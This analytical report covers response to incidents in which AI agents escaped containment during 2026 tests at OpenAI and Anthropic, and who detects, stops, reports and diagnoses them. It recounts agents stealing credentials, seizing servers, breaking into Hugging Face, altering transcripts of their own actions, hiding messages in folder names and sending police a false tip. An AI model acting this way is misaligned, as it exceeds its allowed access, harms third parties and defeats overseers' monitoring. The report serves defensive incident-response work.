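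Reporting targets of this kind start at discovery, so they can only shorten the wait after it, which in most of these cases was shorter than the wait before it. They would have done little for the Philadelphia police, who would have heard nine days sooner at best, or for the victims of the January break-in, who would have heard at least six months late even if they had been called as soon as it was discovered.

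It also imposes no duty on a company that does not look for incidents. Anthropic's clock started on 23 July because the company chose to search its logs. A developer that had the same faulty tests but did not search its logs would have had nothing to report and no deadline, and its record would have looked better than Anthropic's.

Detecting incidents sooner takes different measures from notifying people sooner. Anthropic lists checks that could have exposed the fault earlier, including testing every route to the internet before an evaluation starts and watching logs in real time. By the end of August, it had changed its containment and monitoring and drawn up practices for outside evaluators, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

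It is less clear who was responsible for checking before then. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office notes that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter did not address the question. If someone did see such traffic before 23 July, the detection date in the table is too late, and the victims were told more than three days after detection.

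## What should a developer do in the first hours?

A developer that receives an alert about its own agents should confirm it, put one person in charge, rate how serious it could become, preserve the evidence, stop the agents, warn the people affected and notify the government. It should restart the agents only after checking that they cannot get out again. Several of these steps overlap, and stopping the agents can destroy the evidence.

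The main official text is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. None of its ten headings sets a time limit, and its detailed advice on preparation asks for ways to stop agents "rapidly" without specifying how fast.

Other sources do propose times. Microsoft has described the stages its responders follow, and *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a deadline for telling the government. In August 2026, an individual posted an early proposal for the first 72 hours on an online forum and asked for criticism. The proposal has no official standing but is unusually specific about the order of events.

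| Step | Wording of the US practice | Time proposed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | None |
| Confirm the alert | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure monitors to improve operational integrity | None |
| Put one person in charge and rate the severity | 2. Build organizational and personnel response readiness | None |
| Preserve evidence | 5. Collect, retain, and analyze evidence | Hours 0 to 6 (individual's proposal) |
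| Contain | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | First hour (Microsoft) |
| Warn affected parties | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Hours 24 to 48, for some technical details (individual's proposal) |
| Notify government | 9. Notify government | 24 hours after discovery (*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*) |
| Inform the public | 10. Share information publicly | Hours 48 to 72 (individual's proposal) |
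| Resume | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming SI agent activity | None |

The agencies put resuming before reporting in their list. This section puts resuming last because a developer that restarts before talking to the affected parties may not yet know what its agents did.

The frameworks differ partly because they address different kinds of incident. The agencies were thinking of AI agents that break their limits during training or tests, while Microsoft deals mostly with products that give users harmful output. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project at the standards body OASIS, concentrates on attackers who exploit an AI system, for instance by poisoning its training data. The individual's proposal covers a model that seems to have invented a working attack and evaded its monitors.

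### Confirming the alert

Responders first need to find out whether the activity is real and which run it came from, and they have to work from the record of the original run. In an ordinary break-in they can often replay what happened, because the same input produces the same fault. But Microsoft points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow. A normal result when the task is rerun therefore doesn't show that the alert was false.

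That record needs checking too. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for its security tool, which might let an agent silence the tool or feed it false data. This risk is a good reason for the agencies' fourth practice, on securing the monitors. Responders can judge an alert more reliably if they can compare it with a second log that the agents have no permission to change.

A person should confirm the first alert, because it will usually come from a model. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch and restrain models under test, because of the volume of data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems for this work.

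Microsoft advises escalating early rather than spending long on confirmation, because a needless escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. This reasoning is weaker when there are thousands of alarms. Anthropic's first scan of its old transcripts flagged 9.2 million of them, far too many for any company to escalate each one to its leadership. OpenAI's new rule is that responders pause an activity if they cannot quickly rule out a serious alarm. This seems a reasonable compromise, although "quickly" is as vague as the agencies' "rapidly".

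### One person in charge, and a first rating

Microsoft wants a single incident commander to weigh what the experts report and make decisions. The commander need not be the best technical expert. Google's slides for NIST's workshop describe a similar central role, whose holder gathers all the critical information, runs the main communication channels, keeps one live record of the incident and notifies executives.

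In the OpenAI case, the leaders handling the outage of 5 July might have learned about the agents' message board before restarting the test if they had shared one live record with the two groups that knew about it.

A sample chart from the Coalition for Secure AI makes the commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out both. The commander also consults the lawyers before taking a model offline. Consulting them first makes sense for a product that hospitals depend on, but it is a poor idea at two in the morning for an internal test with no customers. The coalition tells companies to adapt the chart, and the legal consultation is one part worth adapting.

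The commander then needs a first estimate of severity. The coalition suggests judging how far the damage could spread, which regulators might be concerned and how customers are affected. Microsoft adds that a classification scheme built only around stolen or damaged data will put many AI incidents under "other", which gives responders little information.

Damage so far is a poor guide to severity in the first hours. On 5 July, the only visible damage at OpenAI was one server out of action. But NSA (2026) lists three typical harms from control incidents: network activity outside the agents' limits, sensitive data moved elsewhere, and agents exploiting vulnerabilities to gain access. OpenAI's agents had already done the last of these when they took over the server. A severity rating based on what the agents had shown they could do would have been much higher than one based on the length of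 the outage, and would have given OpenAI a reason not to restart the test two days later.

### Copying evidence before it disappears

To reconstruct what an agent did, investigators need its instructions, a record of everything it wrote and did, the tools and credentials it had, and the exact version of the model. Much of this can be lost within hours or days. Developers often replace model versions, and Microsoft warns that AI systems with strong privacy defaults keep few logs, delete them soon and anonymise what users typed. It advises companies to decide before an incident how to reconcile privacy with the needs of an investigation, because the decision will be no easier afterwards.

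NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to run agents, where possible, on single-use machines that they discard after each run. This improves security because an agent cannot leave notes for the next one, but it also destroys any evidence the developer has not already copied. A developer that follows this advice should send its logs elsewhere as they are written and keep a way to stop the automatic deletion.

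The individual's proposal has the most practical list for the first six hours. Responders secure the logs, note which versions of the model and the test were in use, restrict who can touch the files, and record every prompt and output in order. They also keep what they saw separate from what they think it means. Restricting access matters more than usual when agents are suspected of causing the incident, because an agent may try to edit the record of its own actions. METR found transcripts altered this way at OpenAI, though these were all small trials.

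### Stop the agents at once, or keep watching?

When a responder ends a process, they lose whatever existed only in the machine's memory, which can include the agent's latest working notes, its open connections and any keys it had not saved to disk. Watching for longer gives a fuller picture. Cyber responders sometimes let an intruder carry on under observation so that they can find every way in before they close any. But the intruder may do more harm in the meantime.

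On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read its stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. Cutting off their access within Microsoft's first hour would have prevented this. OpenAI was slow rather than deliberately watching, but deliberately waiting that long would have had the same result.

The outage of early July shows the opposite risk, that preserving evidence achieves little in the first days if the test restarts before anyone analyses it. The rebuild wiped the agents' message board, though the board may well have survived in the copy of the server's storage that responders had kept. The leaders didn't know about the board, which suggests that nobody read the copy before the restart.

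The case for stopping early is stronger with AI agents. An agent works at machine speed, so it can do more damage than a human intruder during an extra hour of observation. Agents left running can also destroy evidence by changing or deleting their own traces. There may be hundreds of agents, and ending one run while others continue from its notes loses that run's evidence without stopping the attack. Responders do better to cut something that all the agents share, such as their network access or credentials.

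This suggests a compromise in three moves:

1. Cut the network connections and revoke the credentials, so that the agents can do little outside their own machines.
2. Freeze those machines and copy their memory and disks.
3. End the processes.

Isolating the agents first limits most of the harm and destroys little evidence. This fails if the agents have administrator rights over the systems used to isolate them, as OpenAI's agents did over some of them by the evening of 19 July. Responders should then shut down everything they can and accept the loss of evidence. They can justify watching the agents for longer only if the agents can reach nothing of value and cannot write to the place where the logs are stored.

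NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence before shutdown, but they put both in the same stage, and it is unclear from the headings which has priority when a developer cannot do both. Their advice on preparation addresses this better. They want developers to be able to "block, contain, or terminate" agents, which allows for options short of ending a process. They also want a written policy that sets the response to defined scenarios, with software that enforces it automatically. The responder on duty would then carry out a decision that others had made calmly in advance.

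Microsoft says more plainly that developers should stop the harm first and investigate in parallel. It doesn't describe a step for copying evidence before containment, perhaps because adding a filter to a chatbot destroys nothing. The Coalition for Secure AI includes forensic work in its containment and recovery phase. The individual's proposal puts preserving evidence first but also includes pausing access to the model wherever possible. None of this guidance specifies how long a responder should keep watching when doing so puts somebody else's systems at risk, and NIST still lists evidence collection among its areas for future work.

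Stopping too much also causes problems. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, argues that ordinary response frameworks work badly for AI systems whose reasoning nobody can observe and whose behaviour nobody can control. A company that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend an entire system when only a small part was at fault. This is a strong reason to build separate switches for separate parts beforehand, but a weak one for hesitating to pause an internal security test, since a day's pause would delay some research without harming the public.

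### Warning others

The agencies list affected parties before government, which makes practical sense. An affected party can replace its stolen credentials within minutes of a call, while an official usually has to pass the news to someone else first.

The first message can be short, but it should state which systems the agents touched and when, which credentials they hold, what the recipient should change at once, and whom to call back. It does not need to explain why the agents acted as they did, since the first accounts from both OpenAI and Anthropic proved unreliable on that point. A useful rule from the individual's proposal is to report observations separately from inferences, give a confidence level for each conclusion, and record any disagreement among the investigators.

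Its timing is less convincing. It leaves officials to decide on the second day whether to give technical details of an attack to the people who maintain the affected software. This is defensible when a model has invented a new attack, since the details could help criminals. Telling someone that their password has been stolen doesn't carry that risk, so they should hear about it on the first day.

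The company's own lawyers may cause the delay. The coalition's sample chart makes them answerable for all external communication. Its framework also recommends message templates approved in advance, so that someone working at night only has to fill in the facts.

Developers also need to hear from outsiders affected by an incident, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to set up a reporting channel for this. The channel would help a victim who recognises a developer's server name in its logs, if whoever reads the report can reach the incident commander. It would not have helped Hugging Face on 16 July, because Hugging Face did not know whose agents were involved.

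The agencies' heading on this step is "Notify government." *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* would require developers to notify an agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment if necessary. This coordination would help most when the agents have spread to systems the developer does not control, as they had in July 2026, when some were using an outside storage account and a rented machine.

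### Deciding when to resume

A responder can check a software patch fairly easily by repeating the attack and seeing whether it fails. A change to a model is much harder to check, because the unwanted behaviour may appear only once in many runs.

In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Suppose a developer changes such a model and then sees no attempts in 50 runs. If the change did nothing and each run is independent, the chance of that result is still about 47% (0.985^50). The developer would need about 200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, and for something that rare the developer would need about 70,000 runs.

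Microsoft designed its response stages around this difficulty. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, apply filters and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for similar cases, possibly thousands, and use automation to widen the blocks. They then repair the model or its classifiers (the programs that screen inputs and outputs), which Microsoft accepts takes longer. After each stage, Microsoft keeps monitoring the system under varied conditions instead of relying on one successful test.

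The Coalition for Secure AI suggests a faster option, returning to an earlier version of the model. That works if the new version introduced the fault. It might not have worked for OpenAI, where at least two models took part in the attack.

The agencies make containment the condition for resuming, which is probably the right choice. A developer can test directly whether an agent's machine has a route to the internet, without waiting for an agent to try it. A clean result doesn't prove that the agents are contained, because they look for routes that nobody has thought to test. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

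Johnson reports that they also want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, but only after being told the risks. A short written case for OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have had to explain what the agents were trying to do with the server. Nobody in charge could have explained that, and this was sufficient reason to delay the restart.

### What is there for the victims?

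This procedure is for developers. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the US guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some merit, because the agencies wrote for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, and a company that finds an agent in its servers usually does none of these things.

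The guidance helps victims indirectly, because a developer that follows it will contact them and have a channel for their reports. But the practices are voluntary, and they don't help a victim until the developer notices the incident, which took months in several 2026 cases.

Victims already have procedures. CISA published advice on attacks by AI agents around the start of December 2026. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) reports that many of the agency's longstanding recommendations remain critical, and *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) emphasises speed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a detailed framework for response and recovery in late July, according to *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* (Muncaster, 2026). A victim can close a security hole and replace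 its passwords without knowing who the intruder is, as Hugging Face did a week before it learned that the agents were OpenAI's.

General advice on intrusions is less useful for working out that the intruder is a company's runaway test, or for finding the person who can switch it off. CISA's advice is written for attacks by human hackers with new tools, and a victim who assumes the intruder is a criminal will call the police before thinking of calling a developer. Such advice also doesn't help people who have suffered no intrusion. When a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, they had nothing to contain and needed someone at Anthropic to tell them the tip was false.

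## What if only a few people know how to stop or diagnose the system?

The procedure for the first hours assumes that whoever is on duty can find the right agents, stop them and work out what they were doing. Sometimes only one or two people in the company can do that, which is called key-person dependence. In ordinary work this causes trouble when one of them resigns, but during an incident it can cause trouble when that person is just asleep or on a plane.

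AI developers probably face this risk. According to OpenAI's technical report, only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The report doesn't give the number or mention any trouble reaching those people, so there is no proof that having so few users delayed the response.

### What responders need to know

The OpenAI case involved at least five kinds of knowledge:

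- Which runs are live, and where. OpenAI overlooked one version from the model's family until 29 July.
- Who holds which credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a cache. They used it to make themselves new administrator credentials. Deleting the known accounts would not have stopped them, because the key could always produce another.
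- What the model was trained to do. OpenAI had trained this one for persistence and for working with other agents. A responder who knew that would have had more reason to worry about a message board.
- How to stop it without breaking other services. Many research jobs installed their software through Artifactory, so shutting it down also disrupted work that had nothing to do with the incident.
- Whom to call elsewhere. OpenAI needed help from JFrog, Hugging Face and a storage company.

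Robert Saul, who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with incidents, gave NIST's workshop a similar list. Saul (2026) wants companies to catalogue the accounts and keys that software uses by itself, and to make a single decision tree for containment. The tree should cover what responders can isolate without breaking the main service, and the consequences of doing nothing. In his slides, Saul attributes good responses more to this preparation than to speed, though this is a practitioner's judgement without supporting figures.

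### Knowledge that nobody put together

OpenAI's bigger problem in July was that the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about the agents' message board, although other staff did. A deputy for the model's specialists would not have helped, because everyone who knew about the board was still at the company.

Better communication would have solved only part of the problem. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory and still did not add enough monitoring. The criticism is harsh but hard to answer, because the leaders didn't need other teams to tell them that a server takeover was serious.

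OpenAI's remedy is to centralise its incident response. The plan adds a protocol for misaligned behaviour to the company's existing response plan, and has four parts:

| Part of the plan | What it might have changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers for escalation, graded by severity | Unauthorised coordination between agents is a trigger, and a team saw some in May | Someone still has to recognise the behaviour |
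| A set route for alarms from monitors and employees | The team's sighting in May could have reached the incident leaders | Employees have to use it |
| A list of teams that must join a response | Alignment researchers might have explained the message board on 5 July | It covers teams; deputies for individual experts are not mentioned |
| Clear rights to pause, isolate, notify and restart | Someone would have had to approve the restart of 7 July | Who will hold those rights |

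Under OpenAI's rule for serious alarms, its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes, and those staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 19 July, this rule would have required a pause about an hour after the first alert, well before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. This assumes that the rule would cover that alert, which came from a security tool, whereas OpenAI wrote the rule for its monitors of models' reasoning.

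Responders also need to know what to pause. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type of job, agent or task, and a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. Automatic shutdown is the most direct fix for relying on a few people because it works even when everyone is asleep, although false alarms will end some useful experiments. Without it, a central response team could itself become a bottleneck.

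### How few people is "a few"?

In 1994, a NIST employee posted to a mailing list a fictional report that Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where people objected to using Python because it depended so heavily on one person. Programmers later named the measure of this risk the truck factor. It is the smallest number of people whose sudden loss, for example in a truck accident, would put a project in serious trouble.

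Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub. They used each project's history to score how well each developer knew each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number others made. Creating a file counts for about as much as seven later changes. Developers count as authors of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

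The program then repeatedly removes the developer with the most files until fewer than half of the files have an author left. Suppose Ana is the only author of four files out of ten, Ben of another three, and Chen of the last three. Removing Ana leaves six files with an author, and removing Ben as well leaves three, so the truck factor is two.

Of the 133 projects, 45 had a truck factor of one and 42 had a truck factor of two, together 65% of the total. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. Having many contributors offered little protection. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had more than 5,000 developers and an apparent truck factor of 250, but this fell to two when the researchers left out the installation recipes that users contribute.

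The researchers also asked developers whether losing these people would cause trouble, and got clear answers from 57 projects. Developers in 30 projects agreed at least partly. In the other 27 they disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else could take over. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) notes that this method did best in a comparison with two others, so the mixed result probably reflects how hard it is to measure a project's dependence on a few people.

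These figures don't transfer directly to AI developers. Avelino and colleagues warn against applying them to closed-source software, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for any AI company. The study also measures who could maintain a program over months. A project that would survive losing its main author might still be unable to handle a problem on a night when that person can't be reached. An open project can look for a successor among its public contributors, but a company with a secret model can't do that in the middle of the night.

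### When the tools fail too

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is a well-documented case of experts who could not reach the system they had to repair. It lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Meta, formerly Facebook.

Facebook (2021) published its own account the next day. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check spare capacity disconnected all its data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's servers for DNS, the internet's address book, then withdrew themselves from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres.

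Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network or the separate emergency network, and the loss of DNS broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook had to send people to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the company had designed the equipment inside to be hard to alter even with physical access. Communications of the ACM relays news reports that employees were also locked out of their internal communication tools.

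Facebook concluded that its strict security was still worth the slower recovery. That is reasonable for an outage, which mainly takes a company's own services offline. But during a control incident, delay may give agents more time inside someone else's systems.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Written procedures have the most support from practitioners. When Avelino and colleagues asked what would soften the loss of a main author, documentation came up in 36 answers, more than twice as often as anything else. One project, homebrew-cask, was doing fine after losing its only main author, and a developer there credited thorough documentation and colleagues willing to teach newcomers. This evidence is opinion plus one case, and it concerns maintenance. For an incident, the instructions must also be short and current, and responders need a copy they can open when the company's network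 is down.

Having a deputy reduces the number of nights when no expert can be reached. Suppose each expert can be reached within half an hour on four nights out of five. With one expert, the company can't reach anyone in that time on one night in five. With two, this falls to about one night in 25, as long as their absences are unrelated and they aren't, for example, both away at the same conference. Finding a successor after an expert has left is slower. At dropwizard/metrics, another project in the survey, some problems went unsolved for a long time after the main author left, until another developer offered to take over.

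An on-call rota guarantees that somebody answers, but that person may still make the wrong decision. OpenAI's on-call staff answered the alert of 27 June but let the test continue. A rota needs a rule about what counts as serious and a way to reach someone who understands the model.

The evidence is better for communication channels that do not depend on the failing system. Facebook's emergency network failed along with its main one, so a company should test that its backup is separate. In a break-in, the intruder may also be able to read the responders' messages. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and got into it. No public account suggests that they read anything about the response, but a team that discusses its next move there would be taking a risk. A phone call or a separate account with another provider easily avoids this.

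#### Drills

NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to practise for control incidents, including detection, recovery and reporting. Facebook's experience suggests that such practice helps but has limits. It had long run "storm" drills, deliberately taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These helped when the network came back, because restoring everything at once could have overloaded the power supply and caused new crashes. But Facebook had never rehearsed losing its whole backbone network, and the drills do not seem to have made it easier to get into the data centres.

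Exercises also reveal who is missing from response plans. In *Train as you fight*, West and Gologorsky (2026) write that their exercises showed that documented workflows left out team members and outside contacts. They ask whether "recall rosters", the lists used to summon staff, exist and are up to date.

The closest thing to evidence on unannounced drills comes from two attacks simulated by CISA. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water organisation isolated three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. A government organisation also received alerts but did not act on them. Thousands of false alarms had obscured the real ones, and CISA also blamed "organizational silos". Both organisations had asked to be tested, though at least at the water organisation, only some insiders knew about the test. The simulations measured readiness well,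 but they cannot show that drills improve it, because two organisations may differ for many reasons.

No AI developer appears to have published how long its staff take to stop a model in a drill. A useful drill would be easy to design. The company would pick a night, exclude the model's usual team, and time how long the person on call takes to find and stop every copy of a harmless test agent.

#### Contact lists

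Companies and agencies should both keep a contact list that names a person or office that answers at any hour. The best argument for this is that OpenAI sent its notice to a general Australian government inbox. No one has measured how much time such lists save, and they would not have helped on 17 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch but neither knew what to ask.

Contact lists also go out of date as people change jobs, so someone has to call the numbers to check them. Joint exercises would include this check. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, proposes shared criteria for exercises between agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure. AI developers could join these exercises, or at least test whether an agency's night number reaches someone who knows what a control incident is.

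### Secrecy and lawyers

Companies have good reasons to give few people access to an unreleased model, since it may be both a trade secret and dangerous. After the incident, OpenAI moved the affected models to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. This makes another escape less likely, but it also means fewer people can study what went wrong.

Stopping a model takes much less secret knowledge than building one. The person on call needs a list of runs, a working switch and a few lines on what the model was trained to do. The company can share all of that without giving anyone the model or its training methods.

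Diagnosis is harder to separate from the secrets. METR's investigators had full transcripts but still asked OpenAI to clarify how the datasets had been put together. Some of what they needed was evidently in employees' heads. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

Legal privilege can further limit who has the information needed to diagnose the system. In US law, a company's communications with its lawyers are largely protected from disclosure in court, and the protection can extend to experts who work for those lawyers. OpenAI writes that it retained outside experts, including CrowdStrike, "to assist counsel", but does not state whether it claims privilege over their findings. Lawyers who want to preserve the protection may limit who receives a report, and the engineer rebuilding a server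 might not receive it.

There is no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, which published a long technical account within six weeks. The risk is also avoidable, because legal privilege covers communications and not the underlying facts. Responders can use an ordinary incident record to list which credentials were stolen and which servers were affected, while the lawyers keep their advice separate.

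### When agents built part of the system

All of these remedies depend on someone understanding the infrastructure. At OpenAI, agents had created administrator accounts, repositories and running processes that no employee had planned, and they passed messages hidden in folder names. No manual could have covered this, so responders had to find out what existed before they could remove it.

Legitimate use of agents causes a milder form of the same problem. When an agent writes a program or changes a setting, the employee who approved it may never have understood it in detail. A truck factor calculated from the project's history would still count that employee as understanding it, so it could make the team look safer than it is. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) studies how AI-written code affects such estimates.

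Agents can also reduce the dependence on a few experts. They can keep the list of live runs up to date, search millions of log entries and explain unfamiliar code to a responder who has just woken up. But responders then depend on the agents, and may have to shut down the model they use for diagnosis. Facebook's engineers lost their investigative tools in the outage they were trying to investigate. Hugging Face's advice to vet a model for incident work beforehand applies to AI developers too. The model they vet should come from a different family than the one they may have to shut down, and run on separate machines.

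## What can the cloud provider see and do?

If nobody at the developer can work out how to shut down an AI system, the company that owns the computers it runs on can still turn them off. Developers rent many of their computers from cloud providers, as do the organisations a runaway agent might attack. But a provider usually knows little about what its customers' programs are doing, and its contracts may limit how it can intervene.

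The table sets out three positions a provider can hold. A large provider could hold all of them in the same incident.

| Position | What it can see | What it normally cannot see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents computers to the developer | Who pays, how many chips run and for how long, network traffic, changes to the account | The model's instructions and reasoning, or the purpose of a job | Suspend the account, cut network access, preserve its own logs |
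| Sells the developer's model to its own customers | Which customer uses the model, when and how much | What the agent does in the customer's other systems; often the prompts too | Block one customer or withdraw the model |
| Hosts the affected party | Logins, traffic, and commands sent to the cloud service | Whether a valid login belongs to an intruder, and who sent it | Isolate machines, disable cloud credentials, copy disks |

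### Renting computers to the developer

Providers bill for AI chips by the hour, so they know how much computing power each customer uses. They also know what type of chips the customer ordered and how they are connected, which gives some indication of whether the customer is training a model or running one. But *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) warns that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

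On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers in the company's public cloud environment. Load balancers pass internet traffic on to servers, and OpenAI writes that these may have exposed part of its internal research infrastructure to the internet. A cloud provider would normally have a record of such a change, but because the credentials were valid, the change would have looked like the work of an OpenAI engineer. The alert that day came from OpenAI's own monitoring tool.

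The provider may be more useful once the developer has called it. Agents with administrator rights can delete logs in the developer's account, but they should not be able to alter or delete the records the provider keeps for itself. Those records could give responders the second log they need when they no longer trust the developer's.

Suspending the whole account could stop the agents, but it could also stop the tools that responders are using to investigate them. Cutting outbound network access does less damage, and the developer can ask the provider for it in the first call.

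### Selling the developer's model

Many businesses get their AI models through a cloud provider instead of directly from the developer. The provider then holds the customer's name and billing details, which the developer may not have. If the customer's AI agent attacks someone, the developer may need the provider's help to find out whom to call.

The prompts may pass through the provider's servers, but the contract and the customer's settings determine whether anyone keeps them or can read them. In an abstract that NIST published for its May workshop, Saul of Amazon Web Services lists prompt logs among the records that companies must arrange before an incident. If a company has not arranged them, there may be no copy of the prompts.

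The provider can block the model for that customer, which stops the agent from making further decisions. The block does not cancel passwords the agent has collected or end programs it has started elsewhere. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity told the same workshop that containment has to restrict what an agent is authorised to do, rather than isolate sections of a network. Much of that authority comes from services the provider doesn't run.

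### Who is responsible for what

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates customers from one another, while the customer protects what it puts on the machines, including its passwords, settings and programs. The provider takes on more of the duties in services where it runs more of the system.

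A control incident will usually start on the customer's side of this line, because the customer chose the agent, its task and its permissions. Saul's team can help there, but the customer still has to make most of the decisions.

Cloud contracts commonly let a provider suspend an account that endangers other people's systems, and often let it do so without notice in an emergency. They generally don't require it to, so a provider that sees odd traffic and waits for the customer to reply has probably kept to its contract, even if the delay harms someone else.

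### Modal's part in the July incident

Modal Labs, a New York cloud company, became involved in the OpenAI incident through a program that one of its customers had put online. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the program compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. The agents sent it code and gained full control of the customer's container, the sealed-off space in which the program ran. Modal writes that they did not get out of the container and that no other customer's work was affected.

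The agents ran their first known command with full control at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They then sent requests through the container and published results from it. They also used stolen credentials to enroll it in Hugging Face's private network, which got them past protections around the company's code.

If Modal had closed the program on 9 or 10 July, the agents would have lost this base before they entered Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July. That might only have slowed them down, because they had another route to the internet through OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 12 July, they downloaded the same private 731 MB file once through the Modal container and once through Artifactory.

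Modal probably could not have recognised the attack in time. The actions in Hugging Face's timeline average roughly one every 22 seconds, but that rate may not have stood out in a program that existed to run strangers' code. A source told Mills that the program was connected to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym test, so even code that looked like an attack might have seemed normal there.

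#### Who owned the program?

The public still does not know who set up the program. According to Dubach, Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July, saying that an unknown third party had set up the program and labelled it CyberGym, and that ExploitGym's maintainers had not taken part. Modal declined to comment to Mills on the connection. Modal presumably knows which account deployed the program, so in the first hours it may have been the only company able to reach the owner.

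Hugging Face retrieved the logs behind its timeline from the container while stopping the attack, and it is unclear whether Modal helped. Many cloud machines of this kind last only minutes, and their contents disappear with them, so a host that hears about an incident a week later may have nothing left to preserve.

#### When Modal knew, and what it told the public

The date Modal learned of the incident is not public. Its role became public on 28 July, 19 days after the agents took over the container, when Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters named the company. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told them that the customer had left an endpoint (an address that accepts requests) open and that Modal's platform was not compromised. Hugging Face's timeline of the attack had referred only to a "third-party provider". Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had updated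 the timeline to clarify that nobody had hacked Modal.

OpenAI was less forthcoming. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, writes that OpenAI did not answer questions about Modal and pointed to a blog post, which mentioned four accounts on four services but named only Hugging Face. A source told Reuters that Modal was one of the four. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of accounts entered with exposed credentials, because the program on Modal required no credentials. OpenAI's technical report, a month later, describes the Modal program separately.

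Modal's statement is accurate as far as anyone can tell, and it includes useful advice for customers to require a login for anything they expose to the internet, limit which addresses can connect, and restrict outgoing traffic. But it gives no date or timeline, so another host could not learn from it how quickly Modal found out or who told the company.

### Notices that providers already owe

Some laws already require providers to tell their customers about certain incidents. Under a rule that US banking regulators adopted in 2021, a company that provides certain services to banks must alert those banks as soon as possible to a computer security incident that has disrupted the services for four hours or more, or is likely to. EU data protection law requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to tell the customer without undue delay about a breach of that data.

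Neither duty fits the Modal case well. Nothing suggests that Modal's service went down, and a program for testing code probably held little personal data. These rules deal with damage to the provider's customers, but the main victim in July was a company that the agents attacked from a customer's container.

The newest official advice also concentrates on customers. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), published on 2 September with the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, tells service providers how to communicate during outages. It draws on real failures, including the one at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025. Providers should:

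- state what they know, what they don't know and what they are still investigating;
- tell customers exactly what to do, or that they need do nothing;
- put a time on every update, even when there is no news;
- avoid opening with reassurances, and avoid vague terms such as "service degradation";
- keep backup channels, such as text messages and phone trees, and test them regularly.

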